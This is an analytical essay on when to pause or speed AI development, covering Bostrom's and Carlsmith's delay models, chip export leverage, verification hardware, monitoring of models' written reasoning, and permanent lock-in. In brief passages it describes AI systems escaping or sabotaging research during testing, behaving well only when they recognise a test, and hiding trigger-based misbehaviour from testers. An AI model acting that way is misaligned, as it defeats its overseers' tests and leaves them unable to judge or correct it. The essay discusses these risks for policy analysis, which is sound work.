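In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and until then safety work cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year. The rate rises to 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, drops to 25 per cent for the next year, then returns to 5 per cent for five years. A 1.3-year pause just after AGI arrives therefore removes 48 per cent of the remaining risk, compared with about 6 per cent for an equally long pause beforehand.

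If a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and then launch, when the risk has fallen to about 20 per cent. Five more years would only reduce the risk to about 16 per cent. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would then be 26 per cent, but in the model the extra 6 points matter less than five more years of deaths and postponed benefits.

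The advice to hurry depends on the model's rates, which are illustrative rather than measured. The model also assumes that all of the AI risk arises at launch. But a system dangerous enough to need a pause might escape or sabotage the research during testing, and building it sooner would bring that danger forward too.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate from other causes. If ordinary medicine had cut death rates to the level of a healthy 20-year-old by the time AGI arrived, the best pause in the same scenario would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

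### Letting test results set the date

Bostrom then drops the assumption that the developer knows how dangerous its system is, and supposes that the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A single pass does little to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but a series of failures is strong evidence of serious danger.

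With testing, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, rather than a fixed date. In the five-year scenario, a developer following this rule would launch after an average of 1.1 years if the initial risk were 1 per cent, and 5.5 years if it were 99 per cent. A developer without tests would pause for 1.3 years whatever the initial risk. On average, testing lengthens the pause to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent.

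Testing can also shorten the pause. In a scenario where AGI is already available and later safety progress is faster, testing cuts the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, but people are still better off because the developer no longer delays a system that repeatedly passes its tests.

As with quasi-option value, the gain comes entirely from acting on what one learns, so it disappears if the developer launches regardless of the test results. It also depends on accurate tests. A system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass more often than its real risk justified, and the developer would launch too early.

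### Carlsmith's break-even rate

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a simpler calculation in the tenth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. Carlsmith puts the risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation at about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century.

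Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay lowers each person's chance of survival by at most 0.75 percentage points, and civilisation's by at most 0.1. Delay is therefore worthwhile if each year of it cuts AI risk by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily do this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

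For people now alive, Carlsmith's test is nearly the same as Bostrom's but uses a much lower death rate. Bostrom's 2.5 per cent assumes that people with 40 years left are equally likely to die in each year, but most people alive today are decades away from the ages at which people usually die. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which is close to Carlsmith's 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Carlsmith's rate is better for a delay of a few years. If the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using Carlsmith's rate extends the best delay in the basic model from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population is getting older.

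### What changes if future generations count?

These calculations about individuals count only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, human extinction is exactly as bad as 8 billion separate deaths. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could equally be the share of humanity expected to die, so a one-in-five chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of one person in five. Anyone who also cares about future generations will think extinction is worse, because it prevents all of them from existing.

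Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) asks the same question about timing for humanity as a whole. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so the only cost of waiting is the chance that another catastrophe destroys it first. If that chance is λ a year and the AI risk falls at a rate r, the best moment to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

λ/(λ + r)

If the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the different assumptions give these results:

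| Whose survival counts | Yearly background risk | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive, with Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity, in a more dangerous world | 1% | 8 years | 9% |
| Humanity, with Carlsmith's background risk | 0.1% | 29 years | 1% |

Counting future generations can therefore lengthen the delay from months to decades, but it does not justify a permanent ban. The delay is much shorter if the world is dangerous in other ways, for instance because AI has made biological weapons easier to build. For this reason, Carlsmith objects to demands that AI be proved safe, or nearly so, before a pause can end. The 29-year delay also depends on the assumption that safety research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth every year, which may be too optimistic over such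 a long period.

The table also suggests that safety research could backfire. A government that fears its own destruction more than humanity's might launch once the risk falls to 9 per cent, even though humanity would be better off waiting until it falls to 1 per cent. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 12 to 6 per cent, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* implies that this government will launch instead of continuing to wait.

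Even if people give future generations less weight than themselves, the best delay can be much longer. One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for those who come later. In the basic model, where the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19.

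### Objections to counting only the living

Haggstrom calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people a "deniability clause" that lets him disown a reckless recommendation while others act on it. Replying to similar criticism under the forum copy of the paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse considering only existing people, all things considered, but that this view may be part of a more plausible one and is worth studying separately. Bostrom states the restriction early in the paper and disclaims any particular policy. But in the conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating the restriction, so readers could easily take the conclusion as general advice.

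Haggstrom also points out that launching superintelligence immediately is sometimes optimal in the model even at a 95 per cent risk. In the basic version, this is true only if waiting would not reduce the risk at all. If the risk falls by even 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 17 years. Still, most people would probably refuse such a gamble under any conditions, and Haggstrom thinks it would be paternalistic to tell them they are mistaken about what they want.

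Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, makes the related point that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours delay while concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. This answer covers only relatives who are already alive, not the wish that humanity should continue.

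Another commenter applied the argument to earlier generations. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had been offered a 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of extinction, with no prospect of better odds later. They should have accepted by the now-or-never calculation, and almost certainly nobody would be alive today. Bostrom's defence is that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but governments also plan for nuclear waste and climate change. This suggests they give future people some weight, and even a small weight is enough to change the answer.

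A further problem with the surgery comparison is that most of humanity, unlike a patient, could not refuse a launch. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent. Even then, the majority would be deciding for people with different interests. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait longer for better odds.

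### Will a late pause still be possible?

Hurrying to AGI and then pausing works only if somebody can still pause at that point. In the five-year scenario with a 50 per cent starting risk, building AGI at once raises the risk at launch from 20 to 26 per cent if the pause goes ahead, and from 39 to 50 per cent if competition prevents it. A race may also make the pause less likely by bringing several developers to AGI at about the same time.

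The leading developer could pause alone, which is the kind of pause Bostrom worries about least. It needs no new regulator, but it ends when a rival catches up, and he thinks any lead is only a few months. At his illustrative rates, a pause of 3.6 months would still remove 30 per cent of the risk, and a pause of two months would remove 18 per cent. If researchers needed those months just to learn how the new system worked, a short pause would achieve much less.

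A longer pause requires rivals to stop too. Carlsmith argues that this is less hopeless than it sounds. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, your country has a reason to rush as well. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which is probably more than victory is worth. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do so. This reasoning fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger.

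Even a sincere agreement might not last long, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a secret project needs, and inspectors can't easily detect research on algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold a pause for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

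A pause might slow algorithmic progress by leaving fewer people and chips to work on it, but AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. If they cut the halving time to four months, the project with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in 13 months, before a 1.3-year pause had ended. These systems could also speed up safety work, so a shorter pause might be long enough, but only if people could trust them.

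Countries would also have to agree on when to resume. An international body would probably need to see how a system worked to judge whether it was safe. Carlsmith doubts that the United States or China would trust such a body with its secrets. Any leak would help secret projects catch up. This problem is likely to be worse in a late pause, when the secrets are worth more.

Despite these difficulties, a late pause may be safer than an early one. At the rates in the five-year scenario, a late pause of 1.3 years reduces expected risk more than an early pause of the same length, provided the late pause has at least a 14 per cent chance of happening. An early pause can also make a later one harder. Bostrom warns that people may decide the first pause was pointless and refuse a second, or that better chips and algorithms may accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when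 it ends. The doubts about a late pause are a stronger reason to avoid hurrying towards AGI and to prepare the means to slow down in advance than they are to pause early.

Carlsmith would prefer to require developers to meet safety standards before each new stage of development rather than rely on a single pause. The standards could change if projects outside the agreement began to catch up. This is similar to Bostrom's rule for responding to test results, but it also takes into account what rivals are doing.

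## When does waiting destroy the chance to act?

A government that wants to be able to slow AI down later has to prepare some of the means now, and other means may no longer be available when it wants them. People who recommend waiting usually assume that the option to slow AI down will remain.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. At first they can change it easily but know too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

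Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee what millions of cars would do to the air. Today the effects are well known, but so many other things depend on cars that changing them means changing those things too.

Collingridge thought that people deciding about a new technology cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities, so he didn't expect better forecasting to help. He advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that need specialised infrastructure.

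Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that flexibility costs money, and that without a forecast nobody can say how much of it to buy. Every decision also closes some options and opens others, so it makes little sense to maximise the number of options. The important thing is to keep the ones people will want, which again requires some foresight. Croy thinks people usually have some. In 1990, for example, they could predict the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could predict the effects of petrol cars.

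If Croy is right, there is a middle period when people know a fair amount about a technology and can still steer it. AI may be in that period now. Developers and governments have learned a lot from using it, and the US government could still have two leading models suspended in June 2026. The practical question is how long the period will last.

### Policy windows

Collingridge's account suggests that control only gets harder with time, but the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the US government's agenda, found that chances to act come and go. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon described three things that develop largely separately: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists have developed, and the political mood. A policy window opens when all three come together, often after a crisis or an election. It usually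 closes soon, because attention moves on or the officials who cared leave their posts. Specialists rarely have time to develop a proposal once a window opens, so the proposals that succeed tend to be ones that already existed.

A crisis could briefly make an AI agreement possible. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fairly quick international cooperation, even between rivals. But they add that states might cooperate on AI only if they can check each other's compliance. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty that followed the Cuban crisis, for example, left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections.

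Waiting for an opportunity is reasonable only if the actor will have the means to use it when it comes. The actor may lack them because its leverage has weakened, because it had too little warning to prepare, or because someone else has already decided.

### Chip exports and decaying leverage

The United States can deny China the best AI chips because so few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Washington could offer chips in return for Chinese cooperation on an AI agreement, but China would have much less reason to accept if it had comparable chips of its own.

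China is still a long way from that. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Their central estimate is that it can do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022, but the range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

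A single site is weak evidence about a whole country, but chip production also suggests a large gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. By 2028, growing Chinese production should reduce Nvidia's advantage in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip, from 73-fold to 11-fold. But Nvidia should by then get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each unit of memory, up from nearly three times. Multiplying the two gaps gives a 99-fold difference, so Huawei's output from Chinese-made memory alone would still be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

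Washington could lose its leverage faster through its own decisions. In January 2026 it began judging applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

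Chinese companies could also rent the chips they could not buy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports a forecast that foreign data centres would give China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei's entire output for the year. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that a bill to close this loophole had passed only the House of Representatives when the administration acted on its own.

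The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, four years after the first controls on advanced chips. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is low, at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. It is too early to say how well the rule works, but the four-year gap shows that leverage can be lost over years while the law that protects it stays in force.

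Withholding Western chips from China may also weaken the leverage they provide. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. Developers who can't get Western chips have to use Chinese ones, which gives Huawei customers and helps it find faults. Even a large lead in chips gives a country limited time, because algorithms keep improving. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, a country with a twenty-fifth of the computing power would be about three years behind.

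### Inspection tools that take years to build

Countries that agreed to limit AI would need ways to check what each other's chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on the non-technical methods with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide something. The technical methods could give much stronger assurance, but inspectors cannot rely on them yet because many of the devices do not exist and the rest need much more testing.

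*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the most important hardware mechanisms would take 1.5 to 4 years to research and develop, and that enough data centres would adopt them after another four years. A programme that began today would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, until after 2030. The mechanisms might become widespread just as chipmaking becomes less concentrated, which would make it harder to ensure that every new chip had them.

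These lead times are rough, and the research phase could be shorter now that AI does much of the work. Some of the devices could also be fitted to existing chips. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that certain mechanisms need serial time, meaning time for steps that must be done one after another, however many people work on them.

The forecasts for AI are shorter. tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* quotes a World Economic Forum transcript in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei assumed that AGI could arrive in one to two years and said he would prefer the five to ten years that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expected. The hardware would come too late on Amodei's timeline even if work on it began now, but on Hassabis's, starting now rather than in three years could determine whether it was ready in time.

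Starting later makes it more likely that a crisis will come before the tools are ready. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that makes governments willing to sign an agreement, and that the tools take six years to develop. If work starts now, there is a 47 per cent chance that the first such crisis comes before the tools are ready. If work starts next year, the chance is 52 per cent. A government that waits for the crisis before starting is certain not to have the tools ready when it comes.

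A country could still sign an agreement before better verification methods were ready, but the terms would be harsher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require continuous on-site monitoring, or for chips to be switched off, until then. A country willing to accept discreet monitoring might well refuse to shut down its data centres or let a rival's inspectors into them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to let states and companies show that they are following rules without exposing their secrets, which would remove one of the main reasons to refuse.

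amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces work on these tools to a paper published a month before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of AI companies were still asking the US government to support developing them. Meanwhile, data centres keep filling with chips that lack them. If the world's computing power tripled every year, chips without the tools would make up only a ninth of the total two years after all new chips began to include them. But that ninth would equal all the computing power the world had when the change began.

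### When someone else decides first

Malaysia has many data centres that rent computing power to foreign companies, and its government could have decided how much Chinese companies may rent. Since November, the US rule has largely determined this. The rule applies to American chips even after export, including chips that a foreign company has built into its own products. It adds further licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk that chips will be diverted. Malaysia can still set stricter limits, but looser ones would put its data centres at risk of losing their supply of chips.

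A technical standard can have the same effect without any law. Developers have written much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a country that now prefers another platform has to pay to rewrite much of it. The cost rises with every new CUDA program. It was lowest before CUDA became the usual choice, when few governments had reason to care which platform developers used.

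Countries that let others go first can watch how a rule works before copying it, and they avoid the harm caused by its mistakes. For a small country with little influence over American policy, this may be the best course. A government that could have shaped the rule, such as one whose market or factories the first mover needed, loses more by waiting.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this an imperfect but unusual opportunity, warned that it might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security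 Institute, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Even without any action by a rival, a developer can lose the ability to read a model's reasoning as a side effect of changes that make the model faster or cheaper, and may not notice until it needs to investigate an incident. The loss also makes other delays less valuable, because people will learn less about the model's intentions while they wait.

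A developer can keep its models' reasoning readable enough for oversight by avoiding changes that would obscure it, but this puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that make those changes. A shared rule may therefore be easier to agree on now, while most developers still benefit from readable reasoning, than after some have given it up.

### False urgency

People also warn that a chance to act is about to disappear when it isn't. The open letter of March 2023 called for an immediate six-month pause, but none of the leading developers paused. More than three years later, slowing AI development is still possible and more people in the industry support it, although there are now far more chips to monitor and far more money at stake.

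In October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, warning that time to prevent risks in advance was quickly running out. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier models by April 2026, when the eighteen months ended, but legislation was still possible. California's governor, for example, vetoed a strict bill shortly before Anthropic's warning and signed a lighter one a year later. The deadline was about right, however, for preventing the public release of models unusually skilled at hacking, because the weights of one such model, GLM-5.3, have been public since August 2026.

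Other warnings have been used to justify selling chips to China rather than restricting sales. In September 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chips and argued that American companies should be free to compete there. Epoch AI now expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huang was right that Chinese companies were determined to catch up, but Nvidia also stood to gain from the sales.

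Official deadlines can turn out to be false too. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it. A government that had rushed into an agreement with Washington for better treatment under the rule would have made a lasting commitment to meet a deadline that no longer applied.

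These are a few prominent cases, so they can't show how often such warnings are wrong. They may also make the warnings look worse than they were, because a country that lost leverage in 2024 might not miss it until a future crisis. In most of them, though, the chance to act became harder to take or came back in a weaker form, rather than vanishing on the date given. False alarms also do harm by pushing people to decide early, when they know least about the technology, and by making the next warning easier to ignore.

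### A test for claims that time is running out

Someone who says that the chance to act will soon be lost should be able to name the event that would end it, estimate the yearly probability of that event, and say which options acting now would rule out.

Naming the event that would end the chance to act often changes the argument. Suppose someone argues that Washington must bargain with its chips before it loses its advantage. It could lose that advantage if Huawei caught up, but this is very unlikely before 2029. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Washington is much more likely to give the advantage away, since it dropped one set of export controls in 2025 and loosened another in 2026. People worried about losing this leverage should therefore pay more attention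 to American politics than to Chinese chip production.

The case for acting before more is known depends on the yearly probability that the opportunity will disappear. For the unpublished model, waiting was better if the opportunity had more than a 22 per cent chance of surviving, or more than 62 per cent if the company would probably learn nothing. If the wait lasts five years, an opportunity with a yearly probability p of disappearing survives with probability (1 − p)⁵. Waiting is then better if p is below about 26 per cent, or below about 9 per cent if the company would probably learn nothing. A 15 per cent yearly risk is therefore a good reason to act now if the company would learn little by waiting, but not if it would learn a lot.

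Some actions rule out more future options than others. Research on inspection tools uses up money and skilled people, and it may produce technology that a government could abuse, but it doesn't commit anyone to an agreement. A long ban on training stronger models gives up far more, including whatever people would have learned from those models. Evidence that the chance to act is disappearing can therefore justify the research without justifying the ban. When that evidence is strong but the action would rule out a lot, a smaller step that preserves the chance to act later is worth looking for, such as fitting monitoring devices to new data centres before anyone has agreed on limits.

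## How does the possibility of permanent lock-in change the calculation?

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as who holds power or which values prevail, becomes stable for a very long time. The US government loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and could still tighten them again in November, but lock-in would not allow that kind of reversal. A group that waits too long to influence a feature before it is locked in may never be able to.

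Rulers have often wanted their arrangements to last forever, but so far they have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. After the pharaoh Akhenaten died, Egyptians gradually returned to the gods whose worship he had stopped. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove the usual causes of such failures, including foreign armies, the ruler's death, new technologies and disloyal supporters. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI, and gave it the means to defend itself, that institution could pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. The paper claims that this would be feasible, without predicting that people are likely to do it.

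### Could an institution keep its goals for millions of years?

The institution would first need an exact record of its goals. A written constitution is a poor record because, once its authors die, nobody can ask them how it applies to a technology they never imagined. An AGI that had spent years learning the founders' views could answer such questions, and the institution could store a copy to switch on whenever a new question arose. If scientists learn to simulate a particular person's brain, the institution could even store simulations of the founders.

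Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly by comparing copies and restoring whatever most of them contain. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error in a given piece of data between checks. With three copies, the computer restores the wrong data at most about 3 times in 10,000. With five, this happens about once in 100,000, and with eleven, less than once in a billion. An earthquake could damage every copy in one building at once, so the institution would also have to spread its copies around the world.

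Error correction protects an AGI's data but not its motives. The first doubt about lock-in is that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AGI a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues expect this problem to be solvable with enough time, partly because a dominant institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, and the institution could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could forbid less careful rivals.

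The second doubt is whether the goal would stay the same. A system that runs a society has to keep learning, which may change its goal. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its working systems to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it could load several fresh copies of the original AGI, describe the situation differently to each, and take a majority vote. If an argument still changed the copies' judgments, the institution could ban it. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology so that no new questions came up.

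A vote among the copies removes only random drift. If the same new fact pushes every copy in the same direction, the vote will be unanimous, and a less informed supervisor will have to decide whether the copies have been corrupted or have learned something. Tests can also miss a system that plans to misbehave only when it sees something testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading an AI system's internal workings would expose such plans, but they are less certain about this step than about storage or defence.

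The institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. Strikes and mutinies would achieve little if loyal AI systems ran the army and the power stations. The institution could also assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, hardware that probably had at least the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. If computing became six times cheaper each decade, which is the slow end of the historical trend, that would fall to about $2,400 a year after 20 years.

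Finnveden and colleagues worry most about defending the institution against hacking, because a single attack might do far more damage in a world under central control. Alien civilisations could also be stronger than the institution, though it would probably not meet any for billions of years. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

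This argument assumes an institution that already dominates the world, and no institution ever has. Finnveden and colleagues think that getting the powerful to agree would be a much larger obstacle than the cost. People who doubt that lock-in is possible therefore have better grounds for doubting that such an institution would arise than for doubting that its storage or surveillance would work.

### How ten years in power could become permanent

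A regime could achieve all this in stages. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a world government that can expect to hold power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer terms alone do not make a regime permanent. If a regime had a 20 per cent chance of losing power at each stage, it would have about a one in three chance of completing five stages, or 310 years, and would certainly fall eventually. But if the chance of failure started at 20 per cent and halved with each stage, the regime would have a 65 per cent chance of never falling. Permanence therefore depends on whether the regime learns to protect itself faster than new threats appear.

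MacAskill describes several developments that could help it do so. Some would give rulers more control over the future. If Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design new people or AI systems to approve of it. Individuals might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political views.

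Other developments would remove the shocks that have ended past regimes. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power. A country that dominated all others would have no foreign rivals to fear. Even without such a country, whoever holds a territory when defence becomes much easier than attack may keep it indefinitely.

Some items on this list would do little alone. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so a longer life would help them mainly if loyal AI systems already protected them from coups and revolts.

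MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be excellent or worthless, then after a fall of a third, well-informed people in 2100 could typically predict which with about 79 per cent confidence, instead of 50. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as a lasting concentration of power among humans. The estimate is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model. Even if the true figure is a tenth, decisions this century would have effects on a scale that few decisions in history have had.

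### Waiting while others may decide

Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that some other group locks in an outcome. The probability that the choice is still open after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A group that loses its opportunity has to live with somebody else's choice, which could be much worse than being left with nothing, as the company was in the example of the unpublished model.

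A hypothetical coalition could lock in a constitution today worth 60 points out of 100. After ten more years of thought it would find one worth 90, unless others had already locked in an outcome worth 20. If the chance of others doing so is 10 per cent each year, the coalition has about a 35 per cent chance of still being able to choose after ten years. Waiting is therefore worth 0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × 20, or about 44, so the coalition does better by acting now.

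| Yearly chance that others lock in an outcome | Choice still open after 10 years | Choice still open after 100 years | Value of waiting 10 years (acting now: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 62 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 83 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 89 |

Waiting is better only if the yearly chance is below about 5.4 per cent. If the others' outcome would be worth −100 instead of 20, the limit falls to 1.7 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real yearly chance.

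This calculation is dangerous because every powerful group can make it. Each group that prepares to act first raises the yearly chance of lock-in for all the others and gives them a reason to hurry. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of a book by MacAskill, points out that most of his historical examples of lasting value lock-in resulted from conquest. It concludes that lock-in should be avoided, and objects that nobody has authorised MacAskill's movement to legislate for humanity. Past conquerors also trusted their own constitutions, which is a reason for a coalition to be cautious about trusting its own.

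The coalition's third choice is to make lock-in harder for everyone, including itself. If it could reduce the yearly chance of lock-in from 10 to 1 per cent, waiting would be worth 83 instead of 44, which is more than acting now is worth. But the protection has to last as long as the wait, and even at 1 per cent a year, there is only a 37 per cent chance that the choice is still open after a century. A 90 per cent chance of keeping it open for 10,000 years would require a yearly chance of lock-in of about 1 in 95,000.

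The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *What is existential security*, has made a similar calculation for existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would have another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to lock-in by others. At a steady risk of 10 per cent a year, the choice would almost certainly be gone within 50 years. If the risk started at 10 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the choice would have a 36 per cent chance of staying open for ever.

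The chance of lock-in can keep falling only if institutions keep working. Finnveden and colleagues therefore accept that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest institutions that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. Keeping the future open may require rules almost as firm as those that would close it.

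### The long reflection

Ord proposes three phases in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and keeps it there. It then spends a long time working out what is worth aiming for, a phase Ord calls the long reflection. It takes bold steps that it might be unable to undo, such as redesigning human biology, only after this reflection. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes suggested lengths for the reflection from centuries to millions of years.

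Hanson, an economist, objects that many small everyday choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war, and he thinks it would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

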